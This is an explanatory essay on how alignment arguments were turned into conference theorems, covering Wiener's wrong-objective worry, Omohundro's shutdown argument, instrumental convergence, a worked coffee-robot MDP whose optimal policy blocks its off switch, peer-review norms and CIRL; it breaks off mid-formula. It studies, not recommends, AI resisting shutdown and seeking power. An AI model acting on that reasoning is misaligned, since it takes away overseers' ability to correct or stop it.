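# Turning AI Alignment Arguments into Theorems for Machine Learning Conferences

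## The informal arguments and the mathematics they were put into

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them actually want. Much of its early literature consists of prose arguments about what very capable machines, which did not yet exist, would do with the goals their designers gave them, and why that could go badly. Between 2016 and 2022, several researchers formalized some of these arguments, rewriting them as explicit definitions and assumptions from which they could prove a conclusion. This brought the arguments into the large machine learning and AI conferences.

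The three best-known cases all build on earlier arguments made in prose. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL, NIPS 2016) models alignment as a game between a person and a robot. The off-switch game (IJCAI 2017) models when a robot would let a person shut it down. The power-seeking theorems (NeurIPS 2021 and 2022) concern which actions serve most goals.

### The arguments in prose

The first of three arguments concerns machines with the wrong objective. Its best-known statement is by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) discussed checkers programs that could beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener worried that such machines carry out their instructions literally, as magic does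 in folk tales. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine that learns strategy from a war game may choose a strategy that scores well but would lose the country, if the game's scoring differs from what the country wants. Because machines act faster than people can follow, nobody may notice in time to step in, so Wiener argued that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

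Later writers usually illustrate this argument with King Midas, who does not appear in Wiener's essay. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with Wiener's sentence and pairs it with the story of the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. An ellipsis in the quotation replaces Wiener's reason why people could not interfere, which is that the action is too fast and irrevocable. The remaining words give the argument in the form that alignment researchers now use, that a machine with the wrong objective will pursue it anyway. The paper also borrows an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. If designers reward a vacuum robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, it does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, indefinitely.

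The obvious remedy is to turn the machine off. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio address that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", a remark quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The second argument is about why this might fail. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro asks the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A robot that is off plays no chess, so any course of action that ends in shutdown scores very badly by the robot's own measure, and the robot will act to prevent it. This requires neither fear of death nor a survival instinct. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional. It reports that adults in lecture audiences had stood up and screamed, while a nine-year-old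 nephew easily explained the argument to friends.

Sceptics had two replies. The first is Turing's remedy, that nobody needs to worry because people can switch off any system that becomes a problem. Hadfield-Menell gives this reply to a fictional researcher named Sarah in *The Off Switch*, a set of talk slides. The second, which the off-switch paper reports, is that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs self-preservation into it. The chess robot answers this second reply directly, provided one accepts what Omohundro assumes about machines in general. Omohundro assumes that an intelligent system, whatever it is built from, chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He argues that self-improving systems will move towards being the rational agents of economics, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to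 New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without improving its position. The mathematics adopts Omohundro's assumption of rationality in full.

The third argument extends this reasoning beyond chess. Omohundro observed that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so machines with almost any goal will try to get them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard wording and its name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine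 that cares only about computing digits of pi has a use for all five. Even a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to recheck that it has made 32, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values.

Bostrom qualified the thesis more than its reputation suggests. An agent that can't easily turn raw matter into something useful may find that more resources aren't worth the effort of getting them. Powerful rivals complicate the thesis in ways Bostrom said were not yet well understood. Knowing that an agent has reason to seek resources also isn't enough to predict what it will do to get them.

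The thesis also combines two claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain means would help with most goals, and the second is that most agents would pursue those means. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it. An agent with several goals can decline to serve one at the expense of the rest. Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second with the words "implying that", and does not quantify "many", "likely" or "a wide range". A mathematician who wants to prove the thesis has to decide what these terms mean.

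### A robot, a cup of coffee and four states

In a 2019 exchange collected in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell told Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, that the shutdown argument was "a simple mathematical observation". Russell described a robot that earns reward only for fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that would stop the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this a toy MDP, and a version with numbers is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary of the later papers.

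A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, a robot going for coffee can be modeled with four states: *start*, *guarded*, *coffee* and *off*. At *start*, the robot can either go for the coffee or block its off switch. If it goes for the coffee, it arrives with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 a person switches it off on the way. Blocking the switch takes one step and moves the robot to *guarded*, from which going for the coffee always succeeds. The reward function, the rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, gives 1 for reaching *coffee* and 0 for everything else. The run ends at *coffee* or *off*.

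The last ingredient is the discount factor, written $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The agent's task is to make the expected discounted sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero. Let $\gamma$ be 0.95. Going at once is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. Blocking the switch first makes the coffee certain but one step late, so it is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected reward possible in the model. Here the optimal policy blocks the switch.

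A small change to the setup reverses this result. With a discount factor of 0.8, delay reduces the reward more, so blocking first is worth only 0.80 and the optimal policy goes straight for the coffee. The same happens if $\gamma$ stays at 0.95 but the designer penalizes the robot 0.1 for touching its switch, which lowers the value of blocking to 0.85. In general, without such a penalty, blocking is optimal when the probability $p$ that someone switches the robot off is greater than $1-\gamma$. Russell's version, in which the robot presses the button however small $p$ is, is the limiting case where pressing takes no time or the agent does not discount.

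This model represents the person only by the number 0.1. Hadfield-Menell starts from the same simplification, including the human's decision in the probabilities that determine the next state. The robot therefore has nothing to learn from someone reaching for the switch, which it treats as a chance event. The off-switch game gets its result by letting the robot learn from the human's decision.

Often an agent cannot see everything that matters. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden and the agent has to act on beliefs about it. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 0.2 if someone is in the corridor and zero if nobody is, and the robot can't see the corridor. If it puts probability $b$ on someone being there, going at once is worth $1 - 0.2b$, so (with $\gamma$ at 0.95 and no charge for touching the switch) blocking is optimal once $b$ passes 0.25.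 Say the robot begins at 0.2. It should go. Then its microphone picks up what may be footsteps, a sound it registers 90% of the time when someone is there and 30% of the time when nobody is. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.43,$$

and now it should block the switch. Neither the goal nor the corridor has changed, only the belief. In CIRL the hidden part is the reward function itself, which the human knows and the robot has to infer.

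All of this concerns the optimal policy, which is calculated from a complete description of the model. A learned policy is the behaviour that training actually produces, and it need not be optimal. Suppose the robot learns by trial and error. It tries each plan five times, averages the discounted rewards, and afterwards repeats whichever plan had the higher average. With probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, nobody switches it off in any of the five direct trips. Its averages are then 1.00 for going directly and 0.95 for blocking the switch first. If training stops there, the robot leaves its off switch alone, although in the model it would do better to block it. Real training is far more complicated, and its errors can also lead a system to block its off switch when it would do better not to. Still, a theorem about optimal policies is not enough to predict what a trained system will do.

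### From an argument to a theorem

The coffee robot is already a very small formalization. Formalizing an argument takes four steps, which are easier to see with a claim nobody is anxious about, such as that a busy shop needs a second till. The first step is to choose a model, in this case one where customers arrive at random and a single cashier serves them in turn. The second is to define the contested word within the model, so that how busy the shop is means the rate of arrivals divided by the rate at which the cashier can serve. The third is to prove a result, here that the average wait grows without limit as that ratio approaches one. The fourth is to argue that a real shop is enough like the model for the result to matter there.

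The last step is the bridging claim that a result about a model is informative about the real thing. This claim is almost always made in prose, and the proof doesn't support it. The queueing theorem is true even if a particular shop's customers all arrive at noon, but it may not apply to that shop.

The coffee robot model has four states. In this model, "has a reason to resist shutdown" means that the optimal policy blocks the switch, and the result is the inequality between $p$ and $1-\gamma$. The arithmetic provides no evidence for or against the bridging claim, which would be that some actual assistant faces choices with this structure and makes them roughly as an optimal policy would.

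Some published bridging claims are stated more openly than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present theirs as a belief. They describe the off-switch game, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract stand-in for messier situations, which might involve many people, many machines, deception and physical force, and they say they believe its core insights "generalize beyond this simplification". At the most extreme, they suggest, the two players could represent the human race and the sum of all AI systems. A blog post that accompanied the first power-seeking paper, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, moves from the mathematics to real tasks much faster. It lets one state in a small diagram represent shutdown and concludes that avoiding shutdown is instrumentally useful "in any MDP representing a real-world task and containing a shutdown state". The bridging claim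 is in the word "representing", which a reader could easily pass over because the rest of the sentence reads like part of the theorem.

The second step deserves as much suspicion as the fourth. In ordinary speech, "power" covers money, office, physical strength and the loyalty of others. The power-seeking papers define it as an average of how well an agent could do from a given state across many reward functions. Even a flawless proof can't show whether this definition captures what worried Omohundro and Bostrom.

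### Why conferences

Machine learning researchers publish their main peer-reviewed work in the proceedings of a few annual conferences, rather than in journals as in most sciences. The chief conferences are NeurIPS (known as NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR, while IJCAI and AAAI cover artificial intelligence more broadly. Several reviewers, usually anonymous, score each submission, and the conferences reject most of them. Acceptance helps researchers get jobs and funding, and makes others in the field more likely to read their work.

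The informal arguments had appeared in academic venues. Wiener's essay ran in *Science*, Omohundro spoke at a workshop attached to a conference on artificial general intelligence, and Bostrom, who thanks three anonymous referees, published his paper in *Minds and Machines*. But machine learning researchers, who by the 2010s were building the systems in question, did not routinely judge one another's work in any of these venues. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they defined a formal decision problem because the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments. Thorstad says more bluntly that theorists turned to proofs about power-seeking because the informal arguments had failed to persuade.

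On one account, formalizing the arguments made them reviewable. Someone who disliked the conclusion now had to name the assumption they rejected or find the faulty line, and could no longer dismiss the argument as science fiction. On another account, formalization replaced the arguments with similar ones that could be proved, so reviewers were no longer checking quite the same concerns that Wiener, Omohundro and Bostrom had raised. Both accounts could be true of a single paper.

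## What a theorem offers a conference reviewer

Whether formalization made the arguments reviewable depends partly on what conferences ask reviewers to do. For 2026, NeurIPS asks them to assess a submission's quality, clarity, significance and originality. ICML uses the same four criteria but calls quality "soundness" and clarity "presentation". Its reviewers score each criterion from 1 to 4, give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. In a post about their 2027 policies, ICLR's organizers reduce the job to two questions. The first is whether the paper supports its main claims with convincing evidence, which they call "mostly objective", though answering it can take a huge amount of work. The second is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which they call "entirely subjective".

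These documents are recent. Reviewers of CIRL in 2016 and the off-switch game in 2017 worked from earlier instructions, and NeurIPS introduced its author checklist only in 2021, the year of the first power-seeking paper.

### A prose argument on the review form

Suppose Omohundro submitted the chess-robot argument to one of these conferences today. To judge its quality, reviewers would ask whether theoretical analysis or experimental results support the claims. The talk has no experiments, because the machines it describes did not exist, and its analysis is a chain of plausible steps in English. On clarity, NeurIPS notes that a superbly written paper lets an expert reproduce its results. An expert can redo a derivation or rerun an experiment, but machine learning has no agreed procedure for reproducing an essay. To judge significance, reviewers consider whether other researchers will use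 or build on the ideas. Many people did build on Omohundro's ideas, but a reviewer in 2008 would have had to guess that they would, which is easier when a paper offers a definition or an algorithm.

The author checklist is harder still on prose. NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that omits it. Authors answer yes, no or "n/a" to sixteen items, and a justified "no" is usually acceptable. Three items matter most here:

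- **Claims.** The abstract and introduction should match the results, including how far the authors can expect those results to generalize. Authors may mention a larger goal as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't attain it.
- **Limitations.** Authors should point out strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice, and discuss what would follow if they did.
- **Theory.** Authors should state the full set of assumptions behind every theoretical result and include complete proofs. Any informal proof in the main text needs a formal one behind it.

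An essayist can meet the limitations item with some care. The claims item is harder to meet, because Bostrom's "many" and "likely" have no definite scope for a reviewer to compare with the evidence. The essayist would have to answer "n/a" on the theory item and on the next five, which concern experiments. The rules don't forbid this, but it leaves the reviewer with very little to check.

Current conference rules accommodate papers built around a theorem, even where most work is experimental. Authors at NeurIPS now choose a contribution type, and NeurIPS (2026) defines the Theory type as work whose main contribution is analyses and proofs. Reviewers of these papers are supposed to put correctness first and not mark a paper down for lacking experiments. They may also count a good new abstraction as significant in itself, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for studying emerging technologies.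 CIRL and the formal definition of power could both reasonably qualify as such abstractions.

NeurIPS also has a type called Concept & Feasibility, for ideas too large to validate in a single paper. Authors can support their claims with some combination of empirical, analytical and conceptual arguments. This is the closest the main track comes to a place for the informal arguments, but the bar is high, and NeurIPS still wants strong support for the claims. (Position papers, which argue for a view, have their own track.)

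### Validity, assumptions and fit

A reviewer of a theoretical paper can check whether the proof is valid, whether the paper states its assumptions, and whether the model fits the part of the world it is meant to describe. A paper can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. The coffee robot example shows how these checks differ.

In a conference submission, the coffee robot argument would become a theorem that blocking the off switch beats going straight for the coffee exactly when $p > 1-\gamma$, where $p$ is the chance that someone switches the robot off and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To check it, the reviewer compares the value of going at once, $1-p$, with the value of blocking first, $\gamma$, and rearranges the inequality. This takes a minute, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the reviewer takes the risk of rebellious robots seriously.

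Following the algebra also brings out the assumptions. Why is blocking worth exactly $\gamma$? Because after blocking, the trip cannot fail, which means that the model assumes blocking always works. Suppose it works only with probability $q$, and otherwise leaves the robot facing the same risk as before. Then blocking first is worth $\gamma(1 - p(1-q))$, and the robot should do it only when

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

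With $\gamma$ at 0.95 and $q$ at 0.5, the threshold is about 0.095, so a robot with a 0.1 chance of being switched off should still block. If $q$ is 0.4, the threshold rises to about 0.116 and the robot should go straight for the coffee. If the proof left out the assumption that blocking always works, one of its steps would fail, and a careful reviewer would notice. The English sentence "a robot that wants coffee will disable its switch first" leaves out the same assumption, but it has no proof steps to expose the gap, so the reader has to think of the assumption unprompted.

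Fit depends on the bridging claim, which reviewers can't check with algebra. Conferences ask about fit indirectly. ICML asks reviewers to consider whether proofs rest on "reasonable assumptions", and NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". The assumption that an agent maximizes one fixed reward function in an MDP easily meets those norms, because it is common in reinforcement learning research. But an assumption can become standard because it makes problems solvable, and it may still be false of the machines Wiener worried about. The checklist's limitations item covers fit more directly, but authors fill it in for their own papers.

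The wording of a paper's main claim also matters. If the claim is that optimal policies behave a certain way in a class of MDPs, the proof is enough evidence, and how well those MDPs fit real systems becomes part of the "entirely subjective" question of importance. If the claim is that advanced AI systems will behave that way, its correctness depends on the fit as well as the proof. An author who wants a result that is hard to dispute but still gets attention will be tempted to put the narrow claim in the theorem and the broad one in the introduction. A reviewer who applied the checklist strictly would object, though NeurIPS allows the broad claim as motivation.

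Reviewers often don't check proofs closely, or at all, though the argument so far assumes they do. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages, so long proofs usually go in an appendix, and under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) reviewers need not read supplementary material. Under the 2026 guidance for theory papers, reviewers should examine the core arguments but needn't verify every line. In 2025 ICML asked its reviewers to say which proofs they had checked, if any, and which parts of the supplement they had read.

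Reviewers' confidence scores give some idea of how much they check. At both NeurIPS and ICML, a reviewer who gives a 3 is "fairly confident" but has not carefully checked the mathematics, and only a 5 means that they have. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers of borderline ICLR papers gave an average confidence of about 3.6. If ICLR reviewers understand the scale the same way, typical reviewers do not claim to have checked the details, even where there are proofs to check. Later readers can also check a published theorem, which may matter more in the long run than the checking three or four reviewers did in a few weeks.

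People outside the field can easily miss the distinction between validity and fit. ICLR's organizers say that one purpose of peer review is to communicate credibility to people who can't assess the research but must base policy or business decisions on it. If those people hear that a NeurIPS paper proved something about AI seeking power, they can't easily tell that the proof covers only the step from the assumptions to the conclusion.

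### Whether mathematics impresses reviewers

Mathematics could also help a paper for a worse reason, by looking impressive. Early in his PhD, Zachary Lipton showed a paper to an experienced post-doc, who told him it needed more equations. Without endorsing the system, the post-doc explained that equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) tell this story in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, a critique written for a debate workshop at ICML. It is one anecdote, and the paper doesn't claim to be balanced, but both writers are machine learning researchers and take several of their bad examples from their own work.

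Lipton and Steinhardt call this problem "mathiness", a term they borrow from the economist Paul Romer. Romer complained that mathiness mixes words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but "leaves ample room for slippage between statements in natural language versus formal language". Lipton and Steinhardt add that vague definitions can hide problems in the theory, and that the appearance of technical depth can make a weak argument in the prose seem stronger. In papers about AI risk, the bridging claim is where to look for this slippage.

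One form of mathiness is the spurious theorem, which makes a paper look authoritative but doesn't support its main claims. Steinhardt admits to writing one himself, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the learning algorithm he was proposing. A much more famous example is in the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. Alongside its experiments, the paper includes a convergence theorem, which says roughly that the method settles towards the best solution when the function being minimized is convex (shaped like a single bowl). The paper was mainly about neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex, so the theorem was arguably unnecessary. Other researchers later showed that the proof was also wrong.

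Neither problem did Adam much harm, because anyone could run it and see that it trained networks well. A theorem about how an ideal agent would treat its off switch has no such empirical support when nobody has built the agent. If the theorem turns out to be wrong or irrelevant, only the prose argument it was meant to strengthen remains. Spurious theorems are therefore more dangerous in AI alignment than in applied machine learning, where they are often only decorative.

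Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize suggestive definitions, which give a technical quantity an everyday name and so bring in connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include techniques called "curiosity" and "fear", and "power" is clearly open to the same complaint. They separately criticize papers that present speculation as explanation, which they consider common. As a better example, they cite the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. It speculates at length about a connection with sexual reproduction, but does so in a section labelled "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake it for a result. An author could put a bridging claim in a similarly labelled section.

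Anecdotes can't show how common the effect is, but Jung and colleagues had enough data to look for it. They collected 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, along with their reviews and decisions. They used software to count the equations in each PDF, capped the count at ten because the software makes mistakes, and compared the counts with reviewers' scores for novelty (2022 and 2023) and contribution (2025). A Spearman correlation is 1 if papers with more equations always score higher, and 0 if they tend to score neither higher nor lower.

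| Score given by reviewers | Papers | Spearman correlation with equation count | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical novelty | 6,387 | −0.007 | 0.56 |
| Empirical novelty | 6,387 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| Contribution | 8,586 | 0.054 | 0.0000007 |

The correlation between equation count and contribution is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny. Squaring it gives about 0.003, so equation count is associated with roughly 0.3% of the variation in how papers rank on contribution. The number of tables has a stronger correlation, 0.093. Equation count has no reliable relationship with novelty, although Jung and colleagues write in their summary that tables and equations enhance both novelty and contribution. They did not test whether equation count is related to acceptance.

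They also advise researchers whose papers score low to write concisely and use tables and equations, though they acknowledge elsewhere that their results are correlational. The advice makes sense only if adding equations raises scores, and the correlation could have other explanations. Papers that contribute more may need more equations. Topic could also be responsible. Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found in *An Open Review of OpenReview* that acceptance rates at ICLR vary widely between research topics, and topics surely vary in how mathematical they are. In some cases the review might even have led to the equations, since ICLR lets authors revise during the review period and a reviewer may have asked for a derivation.

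A correlation this small also doesn't prove the post-doc wrong. If authors pad weak papers with equations and reviewers are partly taken in, the padding could help those papers but barely affect the overall figures. Because of the cap, a paper with ten equations counts the same as one with sixty, and the number of equations doesn't show whether a paper contains a theorem.

A better study would compare papers that differ only in their mathematics. In *Causal inference with textual data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach to a different question, matching similar papers among 5,313 borderline ICLR submissions to test whether information about authors affects decisions. But matching can only account for differences that researchers have measured. The cleanest test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with a dispensable theorem and one without. NeurIPS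 already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so such a test is plausible. For now, it is reasonable to believe that mathematics impresses some reviewers, but the ICLR figures give little reason to think the effect is large.

### When machines write and check the proofs

All of this assumes that proofs are hard to write and tedious to check, which is much less true than it was when the power-seeking papers appeared. AI systems now write proofs of research-level results, and proof checkers can verify them. One of these is Lean, a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows. In Lean, the algebra behind the coffee theorem takes two lines:

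```
theorem block_beats_go (p γ : ℝ) (h : p > 1 - γ) : γ > 1 - p := by
  linarith
```

The first line means that for any real numbers $p$ and $\gamma$, if $p$ is greater than $1-\gamma$, then $\gamma$ is greater than $1-p$. The `linarith` procedure finds the proof, which Lean then verifies. A longer file could define the robot's states, rewards and policies and derive the inequality from them. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reviewer has no reason to recheck the algebra.

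People don't need to double-check a proof checker's acceptance, which is unusual for automation. Even for the seemingly simpler task of finding invented references, ICLR (2026) had at least three people look at each paper its software flagged, because the software also flagged many genuine references, such as those whose foreign titles had been translated by the authors citing them.

Lean also catches some unstated assumptions, because a proof that relies on something missing from the file will fail. The assumption that blocking always works, for example, would have to appear as a hypothesis or in the definition of the model. Someone still has to read the file, though. If an author accidentally includes hypotheses that contradict each other, Lean will accept any conclusion from them, since they can never all hold. This is unlikely with two inequalities, but it is a real danger in a file with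 dozens of definitions.

Lean cannot check how well a theorem fits the system it is meant to describe. In the two lines above, the robot appears only in the theorem's name, and changing that name would not affect the proof. Even in the longer file, "off" would be just a label for one of four states, and Lean could not check whether that state resembles the shutdown of a real machine.

So establishing validity takes less work, while judging definitions and relevance takes as much as before or more, because there is more to judge. ICLR's organizers complain that AI systems can generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who can't verify the claims in them. They add that current systems, even when correct, seem to have poor taste in research questions, and they refer to a post in which the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models, call one variety of this output "theoryslop". That taste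 may well improve, but reviewers would still have to tell a correct theorem about a well-chosen definition from one about a poor definition, and the proofs look much the same.

Reviewers could also once learn something about a paper's authors from its theorems. Jung and colleagues describe peer review as a signalling game in which reviewers update their beliefs on signs of effort and readiness. In 2016 or 2021, several pages of correct proofs meant that someone had the training to write them and thought the problem worth the time, which was indirect evidence that it was worth a reviewer's time too. That evidence is weaker now because a machine can supply the proofs.

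The conferences' responses so far deal mostly with volume and responsibility. ICML holds authors responsible for everything in their papers, including anything an AI system wrote, and ICLR required authors to disclose such use for 2026. NeurIPS asks for a description only when AI is an important or non-standard part of the method, although NeurIPS (2026) required people to write position papers substantially themselves. For 2027, ICLR is limiting each author to twenty submissions, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. About a fifth of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with authors on the programme committee.

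Those figures cover every kind of paper, not just theory, and ICLR does not say how many of the submissions were written by AI. Reports from elsewhere are mixed. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a message to a mailing list for programming-language theorists, Milano (2026) describes serving on three quarters of that year's programme committees for one of the field's main publications without feeling overwhelmed by AI-generated papers. Formal proofs are routine in that field, so one might expect a surge in machine-written theory to appear there early.

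The more permissive of the two policies in ICML's *LLM Policy* lets reviewers use a language model to help them understand a submission, but not to assess its quality or significance. ICLR's organizers likewise write that people will never give up deciding whether a result is understandable and important. For a theorem about AI risk, people therefore still have to decide whether the definitions capture what Wiener, Omohundro and Bostrom were worried about.

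## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: value alignment as a game

Wiener wanted people to be sure of a machine's purpose before putting it into the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest leaving that purpose unspecified. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's only goal is to give the human what they want. It starts out unsure what that is and has to learn it from the human's actions. The abstract calls this "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", a larger claim than any of the paper's three theorems.

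### The rules of the game

CIRL takes its name from an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, whereas IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour. IRL sounds like a ready-made answer to Wiener, since a robot could watch people, infer what they want and then do it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in this plan. A robot that watches someone on a typical morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the human's reward. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the human performs the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, an assumption they call "demonstration by expert". Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where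 the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate, whereas a good teacher would slow down and explain these things.

A CIRL game therefore treats the human as a second player, who can choose to teach. It extends the MDP and has these parts:

- $S$, the states of the world, which both players can see.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the human and the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions.
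- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, is the true one. It stays fixed throughout the game, and only the human sees it.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which is the same for both players.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know these probabilities, so they share a prior.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

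The game begins with a state and a $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$. At every step, both players see the state, act, and see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair maximizes expected discounted reward. The human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to learn, though the rules require neither, because they share the reward and a robot that knows more about $\theta$ can increase it.

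### An imaginary coordinator

When two agents each have private information, each may have to reason about what the other believes, and in the worst case the computation needed to find the best pair of policies grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information.

Theorem 1 uses this fact to replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players can see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, and paperclips otherwise". The human applies the rule to $\theta$ and acts. The coordinator never sees $\theta$, but can update a belief about it from the human's action. The coordinator's problem is a single-agent POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, and for every pair of policies in the original game,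 it has a matching policy. It follows that some optimal pair doesn't need the full history of the game. The robot needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, and the human needs only those and $\theta$ itself.

However, the coordinator has a huge number of rules to choose from. If each player has three actions and $\theta$ can take ten values, there are $3^{10}$ possible rules for the human and three actions for the robot, which gives 177,147 combinations at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this obstacle in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the human has full information about the game, an algorithm can compute the human's best reply to each robot plan directly, without searching through the rules.

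Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares the new method with the standard one in a game where a robot helps someone cook without knowing the recipe. With three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 GB, while the new one finished in 0.16 seconds.

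### Paperclips and staples

The paper's best-known result is that an expert can be a poor teacher. The proof is an example in which a human and a robot take turns making office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then works alone and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats all values of $\theta$ as equally likely.

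Suppose the robot expects an expert, who makes whatever is worth most at that moment. An expert makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above, and has a reason to make one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. So when the robot sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. By Theorem 2, a robot with nothing more to learn should act as if $\theta$ equaled its average. At 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

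Suppose a human has $\theta = 0.49$ and knows how the robot reasons. Two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1.00, so an expert would make the staples. The robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes the mixed pair, at a loss of 0.02, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total value to the human |
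|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

The mixed pair is best when 51 is at least as large as both of the other totals, which means

$$\frac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \frac{51}{92},$$

or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. Strictly speaking, most humans in this range mislead the robot, which now believes that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. But this belief leads it to make what they want.

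Theorem 3 states the general point. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathrm{br}$ for the best response to a policy. Then there are games in which

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E.$$

When the robot expects an expert, the human's best response is sometimes not to act like one. A single example is enough to prove this, but it doesn't show how much teaching helps in general. In this example, teaching helps very little. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, expert demonstrations earn a total of 69, and switching to the mixed pair in the middle range raises this to about 69.3.

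### The grid experiment

Teaching helped much more in the paper's experiment, in which a simulated robot moved around a grid. The reward for each square depended on how close it was to certain landmarks, and $\theta$ listed how much the human liked or disliked each landmark. For the first half of the game, a simulated human steered while the robot watched. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone. It estimated $\theta$ with a standard IRL method that assumes demonstrators are roughly, but not perfectly, efficient.

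The researchers compared two kinds of demonstration. The expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there. The teacher chose the path $\tau$ that maximized

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

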